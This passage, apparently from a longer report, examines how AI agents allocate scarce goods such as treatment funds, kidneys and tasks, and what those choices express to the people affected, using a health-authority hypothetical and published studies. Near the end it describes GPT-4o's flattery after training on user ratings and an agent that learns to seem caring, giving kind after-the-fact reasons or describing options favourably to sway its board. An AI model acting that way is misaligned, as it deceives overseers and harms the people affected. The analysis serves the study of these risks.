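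People in their experiments judged machines more harshly than humans when someone was physically hurt, but judged humans more harshly for unfairness and for misusing a national flag. Misusing a flag injures nobody, so the objection is almost entirely to what the act means. The flag result suggests that people discount the meaning of an action when a machine performs it, but it comes from a single scenario, and Americans have strong feelings about flags.

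If the pattern holds for the health authority, a manager who ended the six patients' treatment could win some sympathy by showing that she hadn't wanted to. An agent that ended it for equally good reasons would get little credit for them, because people would judge it by the six deaths, though its reasons could still matter morally. The authority should expect complaints itself, since Hidalgo and colleagues also found that giving work to AI moves responsibility up the chain of command.

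### Stanford's vaccine formula

A dispute at Stanford followed that pattern. In December 2020 the university's hospitals had about 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine for their first round and used a formula to decide which staff would get them. Only seven of more than 1,300 residents (qualified doctors still training in a specialty) made the list, although many residents were treating Covid patients. The formula was a set of rules written by people, not an AI system. It gave weight to age and to the risk of infection where someone worked. Residents are mostly young, and they rotate between departments, so they had no fixed workplace to enter.

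When the residents protested, a manager told them the algorithm had clearly not worked properly. MIT Technology Review reported that many residents saw this as an excuse. Leaders had known days earlier that only five residents were on the list, and had responded by adding two more. Stanford then apologised and changed the plan.

The hospital's managers blamed the tool, but the residents blamed the managers. Until the managers saw the list, they had been careless at worst in using the formula. Once they had seen it and let it stand with two extra names, they had accepted leaving out the residents, and blaming the algorithm looked like an attempt at agency laundering. Most people are less able to recognize such an excuse. The residents worked together, knew who was treating Covid patients and could compare notes within hours, unlike people whose insurer turns them down by letter.

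### Vanderbilt's condolences

In February 2023 a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. Days later, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed its students about the shooting and the need to look after one another. At the bottom, the office disclosed that the text was paraphrased from ChatGPT. The student newspaper, the Vanderbilt Hustler, reported the anger that followed, and an associate dean apologised for "poor judgment". She and a colleague stepped back from their work at the office while the college looked into what had happened.

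The students objected to the choice to use ChatGPT, and their objection would have held even if every word of the message had been suitable. People send condolences to show that they have thought about a loss, and here it seemed that nobody had. In Anderson and Pildes's terms, the office had professed concern without expressing it. People can use someone else's words without insulting the recipient. Those who send cards with printed verses, for example, have at least chosen the card for that person and signed it. If the dean had spent an hour rewriting ChatGPT's draft, the students would have had less to complain about, though they would have had almost no way of knowing.

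The students knew how the email was written only because the office was honest about it in the last line. Without that line, they would probably have read the email and forgotten it. If the office wronged them by not taking the trouble to think about the dead, it would have wronged them just as much without the disclosure, even though nobody would have been offended.

### What weaker outrage means

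The expressive theory gives some reason to think people are right to be less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a person does. A bigoted manager who rejects an applicant both denies her a job and insults her. If software denies her the job without the insult, she has suffered one fewer wrong. Bigman and colleagues don't call the weaker reaction irrational either, and they accept that algorithms may discriminate less often than people do.

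But even when software has no attitude toward people, the company using it can show one, as when an employer never checks what its software has learned. The experiments suggest that people can recognize this when they have evidence, such as the makers' record. The Stanford residents recognized it because their leaders had let the list stand, but applicants usually have no such evidence.

People often can't tell that an algorithm has treated them unfairly. Suppose one invites 10% of men to interview and 5% of equally qualified women. A woman it rejects knows only that she didn't get an interview, which is also true of 90% of the men. A prejudiced manager might reveal his bias in a remark, but the algorithm's bias shows up only when someone compares the results for hundreds of applicants. If the public seems untroubled, it may be because nobody has made that comparison.

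People may see newer AI differently, because current agents converse, apologise and give reasons, whereas the stories in these experiments described software as a statistical system or gave it little character. In Study 7 of Bigman and colleagues, describing the hiring algorithm as humanlike raised the prejudice people saw in it from 46 to 60 out of 100, but their outrage stayed at 52. People seem to forgive a humanlike machine even as they attribute worse motives to it. They may also attribute good motives to it, as Myers and Everett's participants did when they heard that an AI had become more intelligent.

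People are therefore less outraged partly because no bigot made the decision, which is fair, and partly because they fail to notice who was careless. The second reason matters more in practice, because anger is one of the main things that moves people to complain, sue or organise. An institution that hands decisions to an agent can't take silence as a sign that people feel respected. It has to count who is being refused and let outsiders check the figures.

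## How language models handle choices about who gets what

An institution that checks its agent's figures will find out whom the agent refused, but only afterwards. It would be better if the agent noticed beforehand that a choice would insult someone. The language model behind the agent would have to recognise the insult and act on it without being prompted.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether models can identify what an allocation would convey to the people it affects, in one culture or in several. The closest research tests models on manners and taboos, or has them allocate kidneys, housing and treasure. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

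### Manners at home and abroad

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could predict the average rating, from 0 to 9, that 555 Americans gave to the appropriateness of various actions in various places, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average than any participant's own ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%. The comparison slightly favoured the models, because they were trying to predict the average while the participants gave their own views. The models also made some odd mistakes. For example, GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.7 for reading in church, but participants gave it an average of 6.4, perhaps because they pictured someone following a prayer book.

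Three of the same researchers found that models performed much worse across countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared models' estimates with ratings from more than 25,000 people, mostly students, in 90 societies. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at predicting which societies would mind a given action more, averaging between 0.23 and 0.33 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the survey and 0 is no relation.

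The models did better on kissing and flirting, which many people objected to as vulgar, than on talking or reading a newspaper. They did no better than usual on actions that people found inconsiderate. This is discouraging because inconsiderateness is much closer than vulgarity to the wrongs that concern Anderson and Pildes. Asking in the local language helped a little. When the question named no society, three of the four models gave answers closer to the ones they gave for the United States than to the ones they gave for any other society.

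Even perfect predictions would show only what most people think, and most people once saw nothing wrong with the office compliments that Anderson and Pildes call insulting.

### Taboos that nobody mentions

In China, giving a man a green hat implies that his wife is unfaithful. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, collected 2,021 such taboos from 77 countries and territories. They asked models about each taboo directly, for example whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat. They also hid the taboos in ordinary requests, such as one for a cheerful message to go with the hat.

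GPT-4o-mini recognised 68% of the taboos when asked about them in English but ignored those same taboos in the hidden version. It recognised and respected only 27%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 71% of the direct questions correctly but overlooked or endorsed something offensive in 87% of its answers to the hidden ones. These rates overstate how often an ordinary user would encounter such failures, because the researchers designed the hidden questions as traps. They still show that a model can pass a test of whether it recognises taboos and fail to use that information when answering a hidden question.

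The health authority could find the same gap in a model's answers. If its board asked whether withdrawing all care from six dying patients would look like abandonment, the model would probably answer yes. If the board asked only how to prevent the most deaths with £6 million, the model might recommend option A, which spends all the money on screening, without mentioning the six patients.

An agent might instead learn an institution's norms on the job. *NormGym* (2026) tested this by placing language-model agents in communities with unfamiliar norms. The agents learned from breaking a norm, but not from watching others break or follow it. A hospital agent that learned this way would have to treat someone badly before it learned the norm against doing so. In *Reading the Room* (2026), agents had to work out a hidden custom before they could join a group's debate. They copied unnecessary habits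 as well as useful ones, even when they were explicitly penalized for it. Such an agent could imitate everything a ward's staff do without learning which parts patients take as respect.

### One kidney and two patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to choose which of two patients should get a kidney in a series of cases. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The cases came from earlier experiments with people, so the researchers could compare the models' answers with people's.

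In 14 of the cases, the patients differed in age, drinking or number of dependants. Like most people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they departed from people's choices about dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer dependants. GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more when only the number of dependants differed, but their choices stopped matching people's once age or drinking differed too.

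Another 28 comparisons showed how the models combined several facts about a patient. People generally put age first, but might still pass over a young patient who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. The DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age or health.

In cases that divided people, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours a patient would work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity. Waiting time matters on an expressive theory because an authority that ignores it slights the claim of a patient who has waited her turn, even if someone else would live longer with the kidney. But people's choices aren't a safe standard either, because those who count a patient's obesity against him may be thinking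 of the surgical risk, or they may just look down on him.

When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of tossing a coin, people used it fairly evenly across the cases, but the models rarely treated a case as a tie. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin toss more often than the other models, though much less often than people did. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney", made little difference to most models.

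This could matter to the patient who loses, because a coin toss can show that both patients count equally, whereas an agent that always finds a reason to prefer one implies that the other had a weaker claim. However, some people may have tossed the coin to avoid responsibility, and the experiment can't distinguish that motive from respect for the patients.

The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. In the 14 cases, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's. Some of this difference is expected, because one person answering 60 times would vary less than 60 different people. But if a health service used one model to allocate every kidney, the model would replace the separate judgments of many doctors, and a patient it tended to pass over would be passed over throughout the service.

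### Work, housing and treasure

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 20 language models each spent about 100 rounds assigning tasks to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. The researchers treated each task as an opportunity, like paid work. After every round, the allocating model received feedback on how efficient and equal its choices had been.

The researchers measured equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so a score of 1 means that every recipient got the same number of tasks. Efficiency is the number of successes divided by their cost. The overall score multiplies equality by efficiency. (The scores below don't exactly equal the products of the other columns, presumably because they are averages over 63 simulations.)

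| Who or what allocated the tasks | Equality | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version), the best model | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| A rule favouring recipients with the best record | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
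| A rule favouring whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency, because they accept a lot of inequality for the sake of output, but the models look more like poor allocators than principled ones. A committed utilitarian would be efficient, but no model managed much more than half the efficiency of the simple rule that favoured the best performers. GPT-5's allocations were both less equal and less efficient than DeepSeek-V3's, so it wasn't giving up equality for efficiency. Random choice got a better overall score than 15 of the 20 models.

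The models' choices were also easy to shift. Threats or temptations in the instructions made the allocations more equal, and limiting the length of the models' answers made the allocations less equal. Telling a model to consider respect would therefore probably shift its choices, but a change that had nothing to do with respect might shift them as much.

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had language models rank homeless households in St. Louis by comparing their real records two at a time. To keep the records confidential, they used only models they could run locally. The rankings changed from one run to the next, differed between models and disagreed with the households' official vulnerability scores. They also predicted caseworkers' decisions less well than the official scores, which didn't predict them very well either.

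American homelessness services usually try to help the most vulnerable first, whereas medical triage often favours whoever would benefit most. Each rule shows a recognisable kind of concern, and an agent would have to know which rule its institution had adopted. If the agent ranks a family first on one run and twentieth on the next, the family can't see either kind of concern in its place in the queue.

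The most recent of these experiments put models in the position of someone receiving a share. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 150 people with those of models including GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In one case, you are one of four pirates, and the whole treasure is worth $236 to you. You receive a trophy and a jacket, together worth $73 to you. That is more than $59, a quarter of the total, but you might still envy a pirate whose share was worth $90 to you.

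Most models were more likely than people to call their share fair when they preferred no one else's, and less likely to accept it otherwise. When a swap would leave neither pirate worse off, every model took it more than 80% of the time, while people took it less than half the time. But most models never made a swap that helped another pirate and left them worse off, though a substantial proportion of people did.

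The models' standard of fairness also depended on the question. Han and colleagues found that the written reasoning of three models often compared a share with an equal share or with what the others had received when the question was whether the share was acceptable, but focused mostly on the model's own gain when the question was whether to swap. If this carries over to other settings, a board that asks whether a plan is acceptable for the six patients will get an answer based on a different standard than if it asks which plan is best.

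Experiments like these can show which facts change a model's choice, and how reliably, but not whether the model chose something because of what it would convey, since the options also differ in their results. A model might favour a patient with dependants out of respect for her responsibilities, or because her children would be worse off without her. The pirates' treasure scenario avoids some of this problem, but Han and colleagues left out need, merit and past disadvantage, which people often feel an allocation has failed to respect.

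To isolate the effect of expressive meaning, researchers would need options that have the same results but convey different things, such as rationing petrol by number plate or by race. Most current models would probably avoid using race, so the test would also need less obvious cases, such as whether an authority tells the six patients about its decision before or after it tells the newspapers. Researchers would observe what a model chose when nobody mentioned insult, and separately ask it what each option would convey. They could then compare its answers with those of patients in several countries.

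### Reasons before and after a decision

Expressive norms are about the reasons for an action, so the reasons models give for their choices matter. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) used 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. They tested a wide range of models, including GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1. In some runs the model reasoned before deciding, and in others it decided first and then explained. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the reasons as about consequences, such as saving more lives, or about duties, such as protecting the vulnerable.

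About 53% of the reasons models gave before a decision concerned consequences, compared with about 62% of those they gave afterwards. According to the paper's abstract, reasoning before a decision tends to favour duties, but on this average it was almost evenly balanced between duties and consequences. The two figures come from separate runs, so they don't show that a model gave different reasons for the same decision before and after making it.

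Models that reasoned before deciding talked more about duties than models that decided first, but they also saved the larger group more often, scoring 0.79 out of 1 against 0.64. One explanation is that the categories are rough. Samway and colleagues counted the idea that all lives have equal value as a duty, but any utilitarian would accept it, and it was associated with saving more people. So a model that talks about duties doesn't necessarily choose differently from one that talks about outcomes.

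The reasons that models gave before choosing matched their choices more closely than the explanations they gave afterwards. If the authority's agent allocates the money first and then drafts letters to the six, it might give them a considerate reason that played no part in the decision, and the authority would be claiming concern it hadn't shown.

### Whether the choices form a ranking

If a model ranked wrongs consistently, an institution's staff could learn how it weighs humiliation against injury or disloyalty. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4. The models read two short descriptions of wrongdoing at a time and chose the worse one. Each act described violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's feelings.

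If a model treats cruelty as worse than cheating, and cheating as worse than disloyalty, it should treat cruelty as worse than disloyalty. Otherwise no ranking can represent its choices. The seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of descriptions of varying severity and presented each pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 across all models.

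A single ranking fitted the choices in 36 of the 60 sets when the model had to favour the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time. At a threshold of 90%, only 8 sets still fitted, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Swapping which description came first changed the ranking, or left no single ranking that fitted, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, physical harm went from the worst wrong to the second least bad in Grok's ranking.

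When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a ranking much like people's, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at or near the bottom. For three of those four, the ranking matched none of the individual sets. An institution that tested its agent on hundreds of cases and looked only at the averages could therefore credit the agent with values that it would not apply to any patient.

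An important limit of the experiment is that the researchers had to switch off the longer reasoning that many models can do before they answer, because they took each choice from the probabilities the model gave to its first word or symbol. That reasoning might make choices more consistent. Tasioulas doubts that all careers belong on one scale, and one could doubt the same about wrongs. But that doubt would give no reason to change an answer depending on which wrong is listed first.

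### Loyalty and larger models

Making models larger has apparently made them judge some kinds of wrongdoing more harshly and others more leniently. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, rate how wrong various acts were. Most models were harsher than a representative sample of Americans on cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on freedom, and more lenient on disloyalty, disobedience and impurity. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average.

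Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, found that larger models made choices closer to people's about whom a self-driving car should spare. The study compared 75 model versions with human preferences from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from around the world. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the distance from the average human preferences by about 21%. At that rate, a model would have to be roughly a thousand times larger to halve the distance.

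The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The Moral Machine varies nine factors, including how many people are at risk, how old they are and whether they are people or pets. None of them is loyalty, and the closest to obedience is whether pedestrians are crossing legally. A model could come to share the common preference for saving more people while giving less weight to disloyalty than most Americans do. The human averages also come from different groups, one a national sample and the other volunteers in many countries.

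Size may also have the same underlying effect in both studies. Takemoto found that small models varied a lot, while large ones were more alike. If larger models express what they learned in training more clearly, their judgments will be closer to people's where their training agrees with people and further away where it doesn't. Kirgis suggests that training may disagree with people about loyalty, because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. Neither study tests these explanations. The evidence for Kirgis's trend is also weaker, since it comes from comparing a few models on a plot.

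Models show the same tendency when they advise on personal problems. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit about work, friendship and relationships. All three consistently put exploration and personal growth ahead of kindness and connection with others.

For the health authority, loyalty is the main reason to keep treating the six patients and part of the reason to care for them as they die. A larger model could closely match people on how many lives to save and still give that loyalty less weight than the patients or the public would. But one of Kirgis's examples of disloyalty is an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year, which is very different from a doctor abandoning a dying patient. The authority would have to test its own agent on cases like those of the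 six.

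## Ways to make an AI agent take account of what its choices express

If tests show that the health authority's agent gives too little weight to loyalty, the authority will have to change how the agent decides, which it could do in at least five ways. The agent could count people's predicted reactions as outcomes, add a score for what each option expresses, exclude certain reasons from its decisions, follow the norms of a particular role, or pass hard choices to a person who will answer for them. Some of these designs can work together, but others conflict.

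### Counting reactions

An agent that weighs only outcomes can take some account of meaning by predicting how people will react. It would reject option A, which spends everything on screening, if it expected news that the six patients had been abandoned to keep more than 2,000 people away. It would then choose C, which keeps a tenth of the money for the patients' end-of-life care.

Such forecasts are hard to get right. Authorities rarely abandon patients in public, so the agent would have few earlier cases to learn from. Also, if the board chose C and 19,000 people came to be screened, it would never find out how many would have come under A.

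### A number for meaning

The authority could instead score the meaning itself. Each option's score would be the number of deaths it is expected to prevent plus w × m. The value m records what the option expresses towards the six, from −1 for abandoning them to +1 for standing by them. The weight w is the number of expected deaths that one point of m is worth. Suppose the board sets m at −1 for A, +1 for B (which continues the six's treatment) and 0 for C.

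| Option | Expected deaths prevented | m | Score | If w = 0.5 | If w = 2 | If w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −1 | 10 − w | 9.5 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 6 | +1 | 6 + w | 6.5 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A wins if w is below 1, C if it is between 1 and 3, and B if it is above 3. The choice therefore depends on a weight that isn't determined by any fact about screening or the six patients, so someone has to set it and defend it. A board that set w at 4 would have to explain to the public why it chose B despite expecting three more deaths than under C.

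The values of m are just as open to dispute. Ending the six's treatment might seem a partial betrayal even with good end-of-life care, so a board member could argue that m should be −0.5 for C. C would then never win outright, because all three options would score 8 at a weight of 2, and either A or B would beat C at any other weight.

Averaging people's weights doesn't solve the problem. If one board member favours a weight of 0.5 and another favours 4, the average is 2.25 and the agent chooses C, although one wanted A and the other wanted B. Averaging doesn't show that C is a sensible compromise, though it may be one. *Full-Stack Alignment* similarly objects to using preferences to represent values. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, a list of preferences makes this look like a difference in taste, even though each side has reasons that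 the other could answer.

The formula is more useful for finding plans that people with different weights can agree on. The cheaper version of C, with £60,000 of care for the six, would prevent 9.9 expected deaths. With m still at 0, it scores highest at any weight between 0.1 and 3.9. The first of those board members could accept it, and the second would have little reason to object, since B scores only slightly higher at a weight of 4, with 10 against 9.9.

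This kind of score applies to an option regardless of the reason for choosing it. B gets +1 whether the authority continues the treatment out of loyalty or only to avoid bad headlines. Under an expressive theory, those are different acts, so this design captures at most what an option usually expresses.

### Ruling out reasons

The board can rule out certain reasons without scoring the options. It lists considerations that the agent may never treat as grounds for dropping the six, such as that they are expensive to treat or that the public dislikes them. The agent may still choose A or C to save more people. A stricter rule against withdrawing all care from a patient, even to save others, would also exclude A.

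We can separate the cost of caring for the six from the lives the money could save by considering a case where it would save nobody else. Suppose £60,000 would otherwise sit unspent at the end of the year. An agent that still refuses to spend it on the six is treating their cost as a reason in itself. Unpopularity is easier to isolate. If the agent looks after six teachers but abandons six prisoners with the same illness and the same prospects, it is counting unpopularity against the prisoners, which the bar forbids.

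The bar therefore conflicts with counting reactions. If fewer people would avoid screening because of how prisoners were treated, an agent that counted reactions would have less reason to care for prisoners. An authority that wanted both designs would have to make the agent use the same attendance forecast whoever the six were.

The obvious way to bar an agent from certain actions is to say so in its instructions. *Full-Stack Alignment* calls this approach "values-as-text" and argues that it leaves too much to the model's interpretation. One of the paper's examples is an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. Similarly, an agent told "never abandon a patient" might continue a treatment that the patient wanted to stop.

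The paper proposes thick models of value instead, which give values and norms a definite structure, including what justifies them and how they support one another. It compares this structure to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. A thick model would distinguish values such as responsibility from fads and addictions, but would let people decide which values to hold.

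The record of reasons matters most for a bar. A list of preferences can show that someone put a career ahead of relationships, but not whether they did so out of ambition or under pressure from others. A mother in hospital faces the same problem when she knows only that her child stayed away. One type of thick model represents a value as a policy about what to pay attention to, which is close to Anderson and Pildes's view that an attitude is partly a disposition to notice things. If the authority's agent represented loyalty as attention to what a patient needs and wants, it could work out that loyalty does not require treating someone who no longer wants treatment.

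*Full-Stack Alignment* also describes how institutions distort values as they pass them along. On a social media platform, a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes a count of daily active users, then quarterly revenue. A health authority could similarly reduce loyalty to a target for phoning patients within two days. A thick model might help staff see that a two-minute call had met the target but hadn't given the patient what they needed.

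The idea is mostly theoretical so far, and according to the paper, few working examples exist. Even a complete model would not settle the choice between B and C, because loyalty to the six and equal concern for the people screening would save are both real values.

### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them. They reject the common assumption that the system should satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible. In their view, training a system to maximise a single reward suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale.

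The agent's role would make a large difference to the six. An agent with a doctor's duties would reject A, because doctors keep caring for patients they can't cure. An agent working as a public health planner would reject B, because a planner owes equal concern to everyone in the area. A health authority does both jobs, and C is most likely to be acceptable in both, especially if the care is cheap.

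Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that systems can keep different values separate instead of adding them up. The agent would record that A prevents ten deaths and gives the six nothing, that B prevents six and continues their treatment, and that C prevents nine and provides end-of-life care. No option is best on both counts, so the agent can't rank the three. But it doesn't need to weight the values to reject a plan that spends twice as much as C on equally good care, since that plan would prevent one fewer death than C and give the six nothing extra.

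They also criticise developers for confusing judgments about a particular norm with people's overall preferences. Suppose 600 of 1,000 residents tell the authority that they prefer A. Some of them may think that A abandons the six but is justified because it saves more lives. The authority would have to ask residents separately what they think A expresses.

Negotiation favours the six here, because they can come to a meeting and speak for themselves. Nobody knows whom screening would save, and each of the 20,000 people invited has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being saved, so they have little reason to spend an evening at a public meeting. The authority could reduce this imbalance by agreeing on the norms before anyone knows who will fall ill.

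Roles can also carry bad norms, such as those allowing the office compliments to women that Anderson and Pildes call insulting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues require that everyone affected agree to the standards, which would have helped there because the women would have had a say.

### Passing the choice to a person

Under the last design, the agent stops when it finds a conflict. It sends a named board member the three options, each with its expected deaths and a list of what it leaves undone. She decides, and her name goes on the letters to the six. Of the five designs, this comes closest to what Susienka wants.

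The difficulty is deciding when the agent should stop. If it refers every case, the board member will end up approving them in seconds. If it relies on its own sense of what might insult people, it will miss some cases, since models often overlook taboos that they can identify when asked. A written list of cases to refer would be more reliable. The list could include any plan that ends all care for an identified patient, so the agent would refer A even if it didn't recognise the insult.

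The scoring formula could help with cases that nobody thought to list. The agent could work out which option wins at every weight from 0.5 to 3.5 and ask for a decision only if the winner changes. Each of the original three options wins somewhere in that range, so the agent would ask. If the cheaper version of C replaced the original, it would win at every weight and the agent could proceed, although a board might still reasonably want to be told about six deaths.

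### Respect for users and for everyone else

An authority will probably build its agent on a model from a large AI company, so the company's rules for the model will affect how the agent treats the six. Those rules, like much of the research on respectful AI, focus mostly on the people who talk to the model.

Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, point out that developers usually check whether a model's answers are helpful, honest and harmless. These checks can miss an insult that depends on the situation, such as the paper's example "You took 0 steps today! Well done!", which contains no offensive words. Alberts and colleagues propose judging a system by whether it treats people in ways that support their need to feel autonomous, competent and socially valued.

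This would be a good standard for the letters to the six. A letter could let a patient choose where to spend her last weeks, and explain the decision without talking down to her. But a letter announcing A could be as tactful as one announcing C. Alberts and colleagues also give moral weight to how people feel a system has treated them, whether or not the system can intend offence. Anderson and Pildes would treat those feelings only as evidence of what the letter expressed.

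*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic also uses it to train them. It distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should follow, from those whose interests Claude should consider. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build services on Claude (operators), and the people who use those services. If an operator tells Claude to demean users, Claude should ignore the instruction and "always maintain basic dignity in interactions with users".

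In the health authority's case, the authority is the operator and the six are third parties. The guarantee of dignity covers a patient only when she is a user, such as when she types a question to the agent. When the agent ranks the three options, her protection comes from more general guidance. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect the wellbeing of third parties, much as a builder follows safety codes that protect people other than the client. They also list equal and fair treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups among the many values that Claude should weigh.

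This guidance covers the six as people whom a decision might harm. It helps less with what a decision expresses, because it has Claude weigh many things together and does not specify which reasons for choosing between patients are unacceptable. An instruction to prevent as many deaths as possible also has an obvious legitimate purpose, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to give businesses the benefit of the doubt about such instructions, though less as the potential harm grows. Claude might follow the instruction and choose A, or it might first raise the question of the six.

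Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation, but they accept that rules are better when mistakes are so serious that people need to predict and check what a model will do. Decisions about who gets treatment seem to be that serious, so an authority could add its own rule against deciding for certain reasons without contradicting their approach.

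OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. The new version has five core values, including care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care means considering the situation of "those affected", following the norms of society and the relevant profession, and producing dependable work. "Those affected" could include the six, and the reference to professional norms resembles Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal. But the definition doesn't help when a doctor's norms and a planner's norms favor different options.

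The authority could also change some of this. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that businesses and users can alter, with firm limits only where people need protection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that users can now override the principle that the model should control and communicate side effects, which nobody could override before, though the change may make little practical difference. Leaving six patients without care is a side effect that a board might not notice in a plan to prevent as many deaths as possible.

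Mowshowitz also quotes a passage that supports passing hard choices to a person. OpenAI wants the model to point out consequences that someone may have overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision already made. An agent that expected the board to prefer C should therefore ask the board to choose instead of acting on that prediction.

Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI cut back the sections on kindness and loving humanity, apparently because it saw them as guidance on style. If those sections affected only the model's tone, cutting them back would do the six little harm and might even help, because a warm tone can hide poor treatment.

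### Care that exists only in the wording

The main risk with all five designs is that the agent learns only to seem caring. If training rewards a model for decisions that people rate as respectful, the model can earn more reward by treating people better or by describing the same treatment more kindly, and the second is usually easier. It may also learn to give a considerate reason for a choice it made on other grounds. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training strengthens whatever earned a high rating.

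*SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow their developers' rules, describes a related problem at OpenAI. An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which trained the model to tell people what they wanted to hear, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, already discouraged this.

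A developer can easily reward the appearance of respect. For example, an early set of principles from Anthropic (2023) includes an instruction to choose the response that "most clearly treats humans with respect and dignity". That is a sensible way to choose between two replies in a conversation, where treating someone with respect is mostly a matter of wording. But when an agent allocates money, the response that shows respect most clearly may also come with the worst allocation.

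Suppose the authority's agent counts people's reactions, and expects A to keep 3,000 people away from screening. A would then prevent 8.5 expected deaths and C would prevent 9, so the agent would choose C. The agent then drafts a tender letter to the families and predicts that, if newspapers quote it, only 500 people will stay away. A now prevents 9.75 expected deaths, so the agent chooses A, and the six lose their care because of the letter.

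The scoring formula has the same weakness if the agent describes the options that the board scores. With a weight of 2, C beats A by 9 to 8. But if the agent describes A as "a supported transition away from active treatment" and the board therefore gives it −0.2 instead of −1, A's score rises to 9.6 and A beats C, although the six still get nothing.

| Design | What the agent chooses | How seeming to care could distort the choice |
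|---|---|---|
| Counting reactions | A or C, depending on the forecast | A gentle letter reduces the reaction that the agent expects to A |
| A number for meaning | A, B or C, depending on the weight | A kind description raises A's score |
| Ruling out reasons | A or C, to save more people | The agent gives a permitted reason for a choice it based on a forbidden one |
| Norms of a role | C, if it has the duties of both a doctor and a planner | A two-minute meeting counts as looking after a patient |
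| Passing the choice to a person | Whatever she decides | The agent's summary makes A look kinder than it is |

Counting reactions is the method most easily swayed by wording, because softer wording does improve the outcomes the agent is trying to improve. The authority could limit this by making the agent forecast reactions to a plain account of each option before anyone drafts a letter. The forecasts would be somewhat less accurate, since the public will read the letter and not the plain account.

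A score for meaning is safer if the board sets it from a bare list of what each patient would receive, such as the treatment, the money and the hours with a doctor. The agent then can't raise A's score by describing it favorably. A board member who receives a referred case needs the same list, because otherwise she may approve a choice based on how the agent worded it.

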